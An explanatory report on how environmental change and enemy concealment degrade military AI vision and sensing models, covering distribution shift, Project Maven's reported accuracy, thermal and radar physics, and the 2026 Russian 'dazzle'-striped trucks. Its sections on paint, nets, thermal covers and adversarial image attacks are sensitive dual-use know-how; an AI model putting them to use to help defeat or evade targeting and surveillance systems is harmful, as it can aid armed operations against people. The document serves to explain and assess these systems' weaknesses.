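# How environmental change and enemy deception degrade military vision and sensing models

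## What does a military perception model do, and what does it mean for its data to change?

A military perception model is software that identifies and locates objects of interest, mostly vehicles, people and equipment, in a sensor's output. The sensor may be a daylight or thermal camera, a microphone or a radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, and it works at night and through cloud.

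Armed forces adopted these models because military sensors produce far more material than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister says AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month.

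The models use machine learning, so they learn what a tank looks like from images that people have labelled rather than from hand-written rules. They are dependable only while the sensor delivers images that resemble those examples. In a war this soon stops, because seasons turn, units move to new ground, technicians swap cameras, and the enemy repaints its trucks. A process that changes over time, so that past data no longer represent present data, is *non-stationary*. The resulting difference between the training data and the data in use is a *distribution shift*.

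### From sensor to strike

In a hypothetical example, a drone films a road with a truck beside it, half under the trees. The software splits the video into still frames, each a grid of numbers. A detector, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, turns each grid into a list of candidate objects. Each candidate has a box around part of the frame, a class ("truck") and a score between 0 and 1.

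A detector draws a box around an object and labels what is inside, and it can fail at either task while succeeding at the other. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the RAND Corporation, tested three detectors on footage from a drone flown over a Jeep. With nothing on the Jeep to confuse them, all three drew a box around it in most frames, but one often labelled it a building.

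The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the operators have set the threshold at 0.5 and the truck scores 0.62, the system reports a truck. If shadow lowers the score to 0.41, it reports nothing. The score does not work well as a warning that the model can't handle an input. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of ways to catch such failures in operation, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that a neural network can be wrong with high confidence.

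A report that clears the threshold goes to a person or to a weapon. Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, shows potential targets inside a yellow box on live satellite or drone video, according to CSIS. Analysts validate the labels, and a user selects a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach and orders the strike. The small Bumblebee drone also leaves the choice to its operator, according to a source close to the maker quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026), from the defence publisher Janes.

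Other weapons act with less human involvement. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the Hornet, a one-way attack drone with an optical system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so with a map drawn beforehand as the human contribution. These are press accounts, and none gives an error rate.

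Human review catches only false detections. Reviewers see what the model has reported, so they can reject a shed labelled as a truck, but they don't see a real truck that scored 0.41 and fell below the reporting threshold.

### What the model takes from its examples

During training, the model predicts boxes and classes for an image, a formula measures how far these are from people's labels, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. This repeats over a very large number of images, which for military models come from war. *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (Hubina, 2026) reports that the US data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence has added Ukrainian combat footage to the library that its government and commercial partners use to train models. According to a Janes expert cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets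 deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), the Hornet's model was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

A Ukrainian military analyst says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone's AI compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and does not understand the situation as an operator would. This is roughly right, but a detector does not normally look up stored pictures. It uses weights, which reflect whatever distinguished trucks from everything else in the training images. That may be the cab and wheels, or it may be dark tyre tracks in pale summer dust. Either feature gives good scores as long as it appears with trucks, and nobody has specified which one the detector should use.

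*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, states that a model's predictions are only as good as the data behind them. It gives the example of a model with no training images from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in such weather. Inputs unlike anything well represented in the training data are called *out of distribution*, and the chapter adds that models cannot reliably detect such inputs.

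### Counting the errors

A *false negative* is a target that the model misses, and a *false positive* is a non-target that it reports as a target. An enemy can try to cause either. Zhang and colleagues associate concealment with false negatives and decoys (objects made to pass for real targets) with false positives. Enough false positives will overwhelm analysts or lead them to ignore the system.

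Two ratios summarise these errors. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the model reports. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are real targets. If ten trucks are present and the model makes eight reports, six of them correct, recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/8. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

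*Mean average precision*, or mAP, does not depend on a single score threshold. For each class, the evaluator ranks all reports by score and moves the threshold down the list, recording precision and recall at each step. A report counts as correct only if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box by some minimum amount. The evaluator averages precision over the whole range of recall to get one number per class, then averages those numbers over all classes to get the mAP.

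Respectable mAP scores look low to a newcomer. Ferreira and colleagues put the leading model's score on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, at around 63% in 2024. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained to find ten types of military vehicle in SAR images scored 57% on its own test set. These figures are not the share of objects found. A model with a mAP of 57% may find most of the vehicles but score lower because it draws loose boxes around them and confuses their types.

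### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for an input, say the image inside one candidate box, and y for its correct label, target or non-target. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each combination. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, build their definitions on the fact that it splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

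P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x)

P(x, y) = P(x|y) · P(y)

P(x) describes which images occur, and P(y) describes how common targets are. P(y|x) is the chance that a given image shows a target, and P(x|y) describes what targets or non-targets look like. The kinds of shift differ in which of these change and which stay the same.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Snow turns the frames white, but a truck under snow is still a truck, so the correct answer for every possible image stays the same. The model still performs worse because it learned only an approximation of P(y|x), and only where it had examples. González and colleagues describe the problem as regions of the input space that were sparse in training and become common in use. A damaged sensor or a change in lighting can have the same effect even when the scene has not changed.

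In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, if the enemy pulls most of its armour back from a sector, fewer tanks remain, but they look the same as before.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x) that occurs because the label's meaning has changed. Suppose a model has learned to treat civilian vans as non-targets, and the enemy begins to carry troops and ammunition in them. The vans look the same in images, but their correct label has changed. Trench Art's *Ukraine's New Secret Weapon Is Blasting Russian Truck Convoys* (2026) describes a real counterpart, in which Russian supplies move in trucks and Soviet-era Buhanka vans. González and colleagues call this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system because the system cannot detect it from within, so somebody has to supply new labels. Even then, a training label does not settle whether a particular van is a lawful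 target.

Real changes seldom fit only one of these types. Winter brings snow and may well bring fewer vehicles too. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, and that critics have found each insufficient alone for common tasks. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) discusses a mixed case in which the label and a few features shift together while the rest of the input keeps the same relation to them. In a military example, vehicles might move from roads to tree lines, so that terrain and target frequency change together, but a tank in a tree line looks the same as before.

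Field data may not be enough to determine which kind of shift has happened. Images arrive from the front without correct labels, so they provide information only about P(x), which changes under both covariate shift and label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be distinguished from data alone. For example, if a detector starts to report half as many trucks, half the trucks may have left, or there may be frost on the lens. Only the frost would call for cleaning the lens or collecting new training images.

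### The same model with rarer targets

Label shift can cause harm even though the targets look the same and the model has not changed. The arithmetic below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 examines 10,000 candidates. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the model wrongly reports as targets, not the share of its reports that are wrong.

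| | 1 target in 10 | 1 target in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 1,000 | 10 |
| Non-targets | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Targets reported | 900 | 9 |
| Non-targets reported | 90 | about 100 |
| Precision | about 91% | about 8% |

In general, with p for the share of candidates that are targets:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The denominator is the share of all candidates that the model reports, and González and colleagues use the same expression. They also show why precision can fall sharply while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Recall and the false-alarm rate depend only on P(x|y) and the model, neither of which changes under label shift.

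False alarms rose only from 90 to about 100, but nearly all the true reports disappeared. An analyst who used to confirm ten boxes out of eleven now rejects eleven out of twelve, and could easily conclude that the software has broken. Restoring 91% precision at the same recall would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000, some 110 times lower than the current rate. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss some of the ten remaining targets.

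The model's scores also stop matching the true probability of a target. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of a target when 1 in 10 images contained one, the same image has only about a 7.5% chance when 1 in 1,000 do. P(y|x) has therefore changed for ambiguous images, even though the definition of a target is the same.

All of this assumes that targets as a group look the same as before. González and colleagues warn about classes with hidden subclasses, and "vehicle" is one. If the tanks withdraw and the motorcycles stay, the average vehicle looks different, and recall will change too.

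### Changes that nobody chose, and changes that somebody did

How far a test score can be trusted depends greatly on who or what caused the data to change, although the cause has not mattered to the discussion so far.

Weather, dirt on a lens and a new version of the sensor's software may do great damage, but they occur regardless of the model's weak points. An enemy can search for those weak points. It can try several appearances, see which vehicles survive, and put the most successful appearance on the whole fleet. When engineers repair the model, the enemy can start again. It needs no access to anyone's computers because, as the National Academies committee observes, altering the scene in front of the sensor is enough. The striped Russian trucks of 2026 are an example of this kind of deliberate change. An enemy can also cause any of the three shifts, by painting vehicles, withdrawing them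 or putting soldiers into vans.

According to an article from AFCEA, a defence electronics association, machine-learning techniques "were not designed to compete with intelligent opponents". The usual way of testing them does not account for such opponents either. The evaluator sets aside some labelled images, runs the model on them and reports its average accuracy, which weights the accuracy in each condition by how often that condition occurs in the test set. This is reasonable when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model. If next winter brings more fog, for example, the evaluator can give fog more weight.

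An enemy can choose how often each condition occurs in the field, and therefore how much it counts toward the model's average recall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model finds 95% of vehicles in ordinary conditions but 10% of those under one unusual covering, which appears on 1% of the vehicles in the test set. Average recall on the test set is then about 94%. If the enemy puts the covering on every vehicle, recall in the field falls to 10%, even though the published 94% was correct for the test set. Retraining the model to handle the covering raises the test average by less than one percentage point, and the enemy can then switch to whichever condition the model now handles worst, which may not be in the test set.

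An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the two figures can differ. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects, and it labelled 73% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 8% when they computed small changes to the images with full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when they did so without access to the model's design or training data. They made these changes to the image files, which an enemy on the ground cannot edit, so the percentages do not predict how much accuracy a model would lose on the battlefield.

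Worst-case accuracy doesn't predict performance against an enemy either, because the enemy has to find the weak point, usually without having the model to practise on, and then pay for the paint, nets and labour to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks computed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than the academic literature implies, partly because they require so much knowledge and partly because ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better. A model's accuracy against an opponent therefore lies somewhere between the test average and the worst case, and is set by the most damaging conditions the enemy can find and afford to create. It also changes over time as both sides adapt. Zhang and colleagues compare this to radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to whichever side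 noticed sooner and replaced its equipment faster.

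## How much accuracy do season, terrain and sensor changes cost?

Snow, unfamiliar terrain or a new sensor can reduce a model's accuracy by half or more, even if the enemy does nothing. The best-known example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System. Press reports put its accuracy at recognising tanks at about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, and its first scores in Ukraine were as low as 10%. However, several conditions had changed at once in that war, and the reports give little detail about how accuracy was measured. The physics of each sensor is better established, and it explains why a change that barely affects a person can greatly affect a model.

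### Daylight cameras

A daylight camera records reflected light, and snow changes most of what it records. The ground turns white, tyre tracks fill in, and snow covers the top of a truck, which is the part most visible to a drone. A truck with no snow on it stands out more to a person than it did on mud, but a detector may still miss it if no training image had a dark shape on white. Automatic exposure can make this worse because it darkens the whole frame when most of it is bright, so the cab, windows and wheels may merge into one black patch.

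Haze weakens the light coming from the ground and adds a pale veil of its own. If t is the share of light that gets through and A is the brightness of very thick haze, a simple model is:

observed brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × A

For example, suppose a truck of brightness 40 is in a field of brightness 80, with t = 0.5 and A = 200 (all invented numbers). The camera records 120 for the truck and 140 for the field, so the truck's brightness rises from 50% of the field's to 86%. Software can restore the contrast, but this amplifies the sensor's noise by the same factor. The National Academies committee warns that extra noise too faint for the human eye to see can be enough to cause a model to make errors.

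Low sun lengthens shadows. A truck 3 metres high casts a shadow of 1.7 metres when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and 17 metres when it is at 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, the shadow is the largest dark shape in the picture, and its direction changes through the day. Leaves hide vehicles in summer that bare branches would expose in winter. The viewing angle determines which parts of the truck are visible, so a model that relies on wheels will do badly from directly overhead.

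Ferreira and colleagues distinguish changes that degrade the image from changes in the objects themselves. Their examples of the second kind include an overturned truck and people in winter coats, seen by a pedestrian detector trained in summer. Noise filters or a backup sensor may help with fog or a faulty camera, but they don't help in these cases because the image is already clear. Winter in a war brings both kinds of change.

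Altitude matters through *ground sample distance*, the width of ground that one image pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down:

ground sample distance = height × pixel width on the sensor / focal length

Doubling the sensor's height doubles the ground sample distance and leaves a quarter as many pixels on the target. A truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills 140 by 50 pixels, or 7,000, at 5 centimetres per pixel. At 50 centimetres per pixel, which is closer to satellite imagery, it fills 14 by 5, or 70. A wheel is then less than two pixels across, so the model can no longer use what it learned about wheels.

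About half of those 70 pixels also lie on the truck's edge, where one pixel may record a mixture of truck and field. Naval Aviation News (2026) describes how the US Naval Research Laboratory is studying this problem with hyperspectral cameras, which split light into many narrow wavelength bands. Mixed pixels can hide an object or make it harder to identify, especially on cluttered coasts. The laboratory's researchers methodically change the targets and view them with different sensors to learn how an object's *signature* (what it presents to a given sensor) depends on its material, the weather and the sensor. The figures from actual wars don't come from controlled comparisons like these.

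### Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

Maven's first models were trained mainly on drone video of the Middle East, because American drones were flying there. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China what happened when the models were used elsewhere. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews her book and adds a figure from the first deployment. The most quoted figures, including the one for snow, come from Bloomberg by way of a Kyiv Independent article, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024).

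| Setting | Reported result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first deployment from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Philippines, with models that had become good enough in desert | Accuracy of 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early in the 2022 invasion | Detection scores of 10 to 30% before retraining | The Wire China |
| Recognising tanks in several types of imagery, reported April 2024 | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% | York |

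These percentages do not all measure the same thing, so subtracting one row from another is not a valid comparison. The Somali figure measures precision. The 2024 figures are based on the wording "correctly identify a tank", which sounds more like recall, or the share of tank pictures labeled correctly. "Accuracy" in the Philippine figure could mean either kind of measure.

The last row is the most useful because it compares the same system with and without snow. If the figures are recall, Maven missed four of every ten tanks in ordinary conditions and seven in snow. But York doesn't say who ran the test, when, or on how many images. The article also lacks the figure that would help most, which is soldiers' accuracy in snow. A fall from 84% to 50% would mean that snow makes tanks hard for people to see too, while a score near 80% would mean that the weakness is specific to the model.

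The 84% figure for humans is also odd because Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline. The figure may come from a later comparison, or from a separate one by a single unit. Manson works for Bloomberg, which published the 2024 figures, so her interviews and York's article may draw on the same reporting. It would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmation of each other.

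The effect of snow alone is even harder to isolate in the early Ukrainian scores, because the background, the weather and the targets had all changed together. On the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that in February 2022 the AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". According to her account in The Wire China, the models also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. A model can find every tank in a field and still fail at this if nobody labelled wrecks separately in the training data.

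An error of this type, whatever its cause, is worse than its percentage suggests because it tends to repeat. Suppose a model has a recall of 30% and a drone passes over the same tank five times. If the misses were independent, the chance of finding the tank at least once would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if the model misses the tank because of the snow on it, the model will probably miss it on all five passes, since the snow is there each time. More footage from the same camera therefore adds little.

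The scores in Ukraine recovered. American forces gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them. According to the podcast, this happened overnight, but Manson says in The Wire China that it took time. Both may be true if one round of training took a night and collecting enough images took weeks. Kraus writes that by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently giving the Ukrainians locations found with Maven's help. This is evidence that the system had become useful, but the number of locations passed on doesn't measure its accuracy.

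Newer accounts of Maven's performance give no percentages. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, lists getting the models to match or exceed human performance among the objectives that Maven has helped commands with. It gives no figure, test or condition for that claim. Manson's account of recent work on ships is that the models can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy is still not where anyone would want it. The 30% for snow is an old number from an unnamed test and should not be used to describe what Maven can do in 2026.

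### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. It works in the dark, and paint colour and low sun have little effect on it. It needs a difference in temperature between the target and the ground behind it, and this difference changes throughout the day.

Thin metal heats and cools faster than soil. For a parked truck on a clear day, with invented temperatures, it might go like this:

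| Time | Truck | Field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 45°C | 32°C | +13 |
| 20:00 | 20°C | 20°C | 0 |
| 04:00 | 6°C | 11°C | −5 |
| 08:00 | 14°C | 14°C | 0 |

In a thermal image, the truck is brighter than its background in the afternoon and darker before dawn. Twice a day, between these states, it reaches *thermal crossover*, when it is nearly the same temperature as its background and much of its outline disappears. A model trained only on afternoon footage has had no examples of the darker truck. A running engine helps because it creates a hot spot that doesn't depend on the weather, but the model then has to recognise a truck from its engine alone.

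The pattern in the table changes with the seasons and the weather. Cloud and rain reduce the daily temperature swing, so the truck may stay faint for days. People are harder to see against summer pavement that is about as warm as their clothes, and easier to see against frozen ground, although a thick coat keeps heat in and makes its wearer look colder. Winter can therefore improve thermal images of people while degrading daylight images. Many thermal cameras also rescale each frame so that its coldest point is black and its hottest is white, so one burning vehicle can turn everything else in view a similar dark grey.

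To study such changes, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) collected thermal video over eight months for *Seasons in Drift*, with boxes drawn around the objects and a record of the weather. The time span matters more than the number of frames because, as they point out, seasonal patterns show up only in data that cover a long period, and few datasets do. A later extension, described in ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*, covers 188 days between May 2020 and April 2021. It has 1,689 two-minute clips at one frame per second, about 200,000 frames in total, from all hours of the day. The labels cover people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles on the harbour front of Aalborg in Denmark.

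Because the camera never moved, the terrain, viewing angle and sensor stayed the same, so any change in the detector's results must come from time, weather or who is on the quay. The paper introducing the dataset reports that computer vision generally performs significantly worse outdoors than in the laboratory, and it distinguishes gradual, recurring and sudden changes. The distinction matters in practice because a few days of footage will cover night, which recurs, while autumn arrives gradually and takes months to cover. A sudden downpour can degrade performance within minutes.

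They call all of this concept drift. In this report's terms, it is mostly covariate shift, which makes the model easier to repair because the old labels remain valid.

Hour, season and weather combine in so many ways that covering the variation outdoors would take a very large amount of labelled data, according to Jacques Junior, Nasrollahi and colleagues. They ran a public competition on the extended data in 2022 to find methods that need less. A newer version of the dataset, *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025), attaches temperature, humidity and solar radiation to each clip, so an evaluator can investigate whether a detector fails because of the season or because of a loss of sunlight. A drone over a front line would add changes of height, angle and terrain, which a fixed harbour camera cannot represent.

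*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares YOLO detectors, a widely used family of fast models, on several public thermal datasets in which the targets are drones. Even the best configurations missed more than 40% of targets. Small targets, difficult backgrounds and thermal crossover made detection less reliable.

That 40% is a level of performance rather than a drop, so it can't be compared with Maven's fall from 60% to 30%. The detectors had trouble both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere, partly because of flaws in the datasets. A drone in the sky is also a much smaller target than a truck. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that switching from daylight to thermal cameras solves the problem of changing conditions.

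### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar avoids most problems of light and cloud, but its images depend heavily on geometry. A flat metal plate reflects radar much like a mirror, so most of the energy misses the sensor unless the plate faces it. Where two or three plates meet at right angles, they reflect the energy straight back, which makes simple metal reflectors useful as radar decoys. A vehicle therefore appears as scattered bright points where plates and corners face the right way, and much of its body may be dark.

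If the vehicle or the aircraft turns by a few degrees, some of those points disappear and others appear. A person can see that two photographs taken from slightly different angles show the same truck. Two radar images may have much less in common, so a model that has learned one pattern may not recognize the other. Turning a tank's turret, opening a hatch or strapping fuel drums to the back also changes the pattern, because it creates some corners and removes others.

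The surroundings also affect the radar image. Some energy bounces from the ground to the vehicle's side and then back to the radar, and wet soil reflects differently from dry. Trees add echoes and block others. The vehicle also casts a radar shadow, an area of ground behind it that the beam can't reach. Its length depends on how steeply the beam comes down. The shadow helps show the vehicle's shape as long as the ground behind it is open and level.

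Each kind of change multiplies the number of images needed. Photographing one vehicle type at every 5 degrees of rotation takes 72 images. Adding five steepness angles, ten turret positions and four states of the ground raises the total to 72 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 14,400, and that doesn't include vehicles parked under trees. No army can collect that many images of an enemy's newest tank. The RAND study's SAR detector earned its score on the study's own test set, so the score doesn't show how much accuracy the detector would lose under changes like these.

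### The same scene through a different sensor

Ferreira and colleagues list sensor faults including stuck pixels, shifted pixels and random noise, each of which puts patterns into the image that no real scene contains. A replacement camera with a different lens or colour balance has a similar effect even when it works perfectly.

Some of the US military's experimental drone boats have a single camera, and Manson told The Wire China that a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. Several lenses make this less likely, so part of the remedy is the boat's design, which more training can't replace.

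Moving a model to another platform is a larger change. According to the podcast with Bateman and Manson, the Pentagon tried to adapt Maven's algorithms, which had been used to find things like tanks in satellite images, to run aboard drones and recognise Chinese warships. The sensor, height, target and background all changed. Manson says that automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded. She puts much of the blame on late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone, so the failure is poor evidence about the effect of distribution shift. It does show that an army can't assume a model will work on a new platform just because it worked on the old one.

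### Why near-perfect test scores do not carry over

Target recognition research often uses sets of small images, each cropped and centred on one vehicle. A model can score close to 100% on such a set and perform far worse in the field, for reasons mostly unrelated to weather.

When an image has already been cropped to the vehicle, the model only has to name it, which is easier than having to find it as well. Ferreira and colleagues put the best accuracy at naming the content of a picture at close to 91% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. That is far above the best mAP for finding and naming objects on COCO, though the two scores are different measures, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder the second task is.

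Finding a vehicle in a full video frame is harder partly because there is so much background. A frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels contains 2,304 squares of 60 by 60 pixels. A classifier that wrongly reports a vehicle in 1% of empty squares produces about 23 false alarms per frame, even though that error rate would look excellent on a test set. If the frame contains one truck, the analyst has to find it among the false alarms.

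A cropped set may also contain clues that will not exist in the field. If a team photographs all its tanks on gravel on Monday and all its trucks on grass on Tuesday, a model could separate the two using only the ground in the image. Test images picked at random from the same two days would contain the same clue, so the model would score close to perfect. Random selection also causes problems with video, because consecutive frames are almost identical and near-copies of the training images end up in the test set.

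According to the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, a model's results are reliable only when the conditions of use match its training data. A random split guarantees that match between training and test data, but conditions in war may differ. Testing on a whole place, season or camera left out of training gives a lower score but a better estimate of how the model will perform in use.

### Larger models and synthetic data

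These losses come from conditions missing in the training data, so a larger model might avoid them if it was first trained on a huge variety of ordinary images that included enough snow. Computer-generated images might also supply the conditions that nobody managed to photograph.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* found that the make-up of the training data influenced results more than the model's design or capacity. This suggests that a team with money for one improvement should spend it on better training images. But the comparison covers YOLO-based detectors, which are built for speed. A far larger model with much broader training might still lose less accuracy, though it may not fit on board a drone.

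In the same work, synthetic data is still more a plan than a result. The next step is to generate thermal images with realistic flaws and find out how accurate the simulated heat must be for training on it to improve a detector's performance on real footage. If the renderer gets the cooling of metal slightly wrong, a detector trained on its images would learn to expect crossover at the wrong hour. NGA also lists synthetic learning and labelling among the things it is exploring. But according to The Wire China, the agency has a $700 million contract for data labelling alone, which suggests that it does not expect to do without labelled images soon.

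Collecting more real data doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and Manson says that accuracy is still unsatisfactory despite an enormous amount of data. Her account doesn't break the images down by weather or sea state. If most of them show ships in clear weather, adding more of the same kind would do little to improve accuracy when there is spray on the camera lens.

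## How do paint, nets and coverings hide a target from a model?

A covering can hide a truck by stopping the light, heat or radar echo that would identify it from reaching the sensor, as thick smoke does with light. It can also leave the truck in full view but make it unlike any truck in the training data. For example, a detector may not report a truck with black and white stripes, even though a person sees it at once.

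This matters because retraining can teach a model what a striped truck looks like, but it can't recover information that the sensor never received. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. With x for the image and the same probabilities as before:

P(target|x) / P(non-target|x) = [P(x|target) / P(x|non-target)] × [P(target) / P(non-target)]

The first bracket is the evidence in the image, or how many times more likely a target is to produce that image than a non-target is. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is a truck, so the odds before looking are 1 to 99 (all numbers here are invented). If a truck is 1,000 times more likely than a non-truck to produce a clear truck image, seeing one raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Under perfect concealment the bracket equals 1, and the probability stays at 1% however good the model is. For a striped truck the bracket is still very large,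 since few other things on a road have such stripes, and the model fails only because its training included no striped trucks.

### Methods that remove information

Smoke is the simplest case, because it acts like very thick haze. In the earlier haze example, half the light got through, and software could restore the contrast. If only 1% gets through, the brightness difference of 40 between truck and field shrinks to 0.4, less than one step on an ordinary camera's 256-step scale. The brightness of drifting smoke varies across the image by far more than 0.4, so software that amplifies the contrast mostly amplifies variations in the smoke.

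A camouflage net covers only part of a truck's surface. If it covers 80% and its gaps are narrower than one pixel, each pixel mixes four parts net with one part truck, and the contrast between cab and window falls to a fifth of its original value. Branches have the same effect until they wilt. Mud hides much less because it leaves the outline and shadow visible, though it covers markings, stops glass from glinting and brings the truck's colour closer to the ground's.

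A thermal cover puts insulation between a truck's hot metal and the camera, so the camera records the outside of the cover. The aim is to keep the truck at thermal crossover all day. If the cover cuts the afternoon difference between truck and field from 13 degrees to 1, the truck still appears in the image, because a thermal camera can register differences far smaller than 1 degree. But if bare soil and grass in the same field differ by 3 degrees, the truck is one faint patch among many. Driving spoils the effect because the engine's heat has to escape somewhere.

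Each of these methods works against particular sensors. A net that hides a truck's shape from a daylight camera may hide little of its heat, and radar passes through smoke. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, but some green paints do not, so a camera that detects near-infrared can tell such paint from leaves even when the two look identical to a person. Similarly, data in which a person can't see a target may still contain information that software can use to find it.

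Few coverings hide every sign of a target. A truck under a net still forms a mound with a shadow, often at the end of a pair of tyre tracks, and engineers can train a model to flag such mounds. The model will then also flag netted woodpiles, because the net hides the features that distinguish them from trucks. Retraining can therefore restore some recall against nets, but it lowers precision.

### The striped trucks of 2026

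In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold black and white began to circulate online. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra lines and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both appeared on heavy trucks, and the paint extended over the wheels and tyres.

The trucks had become much more dangerous to drive. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, drawing on The Telegraph, reports that strikes in the zone well behind the front quadrupled between February and May, and that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. The Hornet, one of the main weapons in this campaign, reportedly costs $6,000 according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, or about $4,600 according to Vesti.bg.

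Commentators call the paint "dazzle camouflage", after the geometric patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in the First World War. The naval patterns made a ship's speed and course harder to judge, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist. The stripes on a truck are instead meant to stop software from recognising it as a truck, so dazzle's record at sea is not evidence of how well they work.

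Geert De Cubber, an engineer at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a pattern missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint puts vehicles outside the distribution of the detector's training data.

This is plausible given how a detector works. Its first layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine the resulting edges into parts such as wheels and windscreens. If a truck's door differs from its frame by 15 brightness levels and a white stripe differs from a black one by 190 (invented numbers again), the strongest edges follow the stripes instead of the truck's parts. Paint across the wheels also disrupts a feature that the detector might otherwise still have recognised.

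De Cubber also explained why engineers can't simply make the model accept a wider range of vehicles. A model trained to recognize military buses should not also count school buses as military, and the Hornets search for targets on roads that soldiers and civilians share. But the more narrowly engineers define a military truck, the less a real one has to change before it no longer fits the definition.

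### Who is looking at the truck?

Critics usually object that the stripes don't fool people. Defence Express, a Ukrainian military analysis outlet that Vesti.bg quotes, expects the paint to have little effect, except perhaps a psychological one, once a human operator has a truck in their sights. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Newdick says stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to the eye than dark green does.

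The paint helps Ukraine if the drone's operator watches the whole video, but an operator who sees only what the software flags will not see a truck that it misses. RFE/RL says that the Hornet's design could let one person oversee several drones at once. That person would have to rely on the flags. Newdick thinks the paint is meant to disrupt the search for targets rather than the final attack.

The final attack is probably harder to disrupt with paint than target detection is. RFE/RL describes an operator picking an object and the drone then flying at it. Software can follow a patch of the image from one frame to the next without classifying it as a truck, and strong stripes may make the patch easier to follow. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a syndicated France 24 article, says that the Hornet uses its AI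 in this last phase. If he is right and the AI does nothing earlier, the paint can do little to confuse it. According to other descriptions, including Janes's, the Hornet also detects targets.

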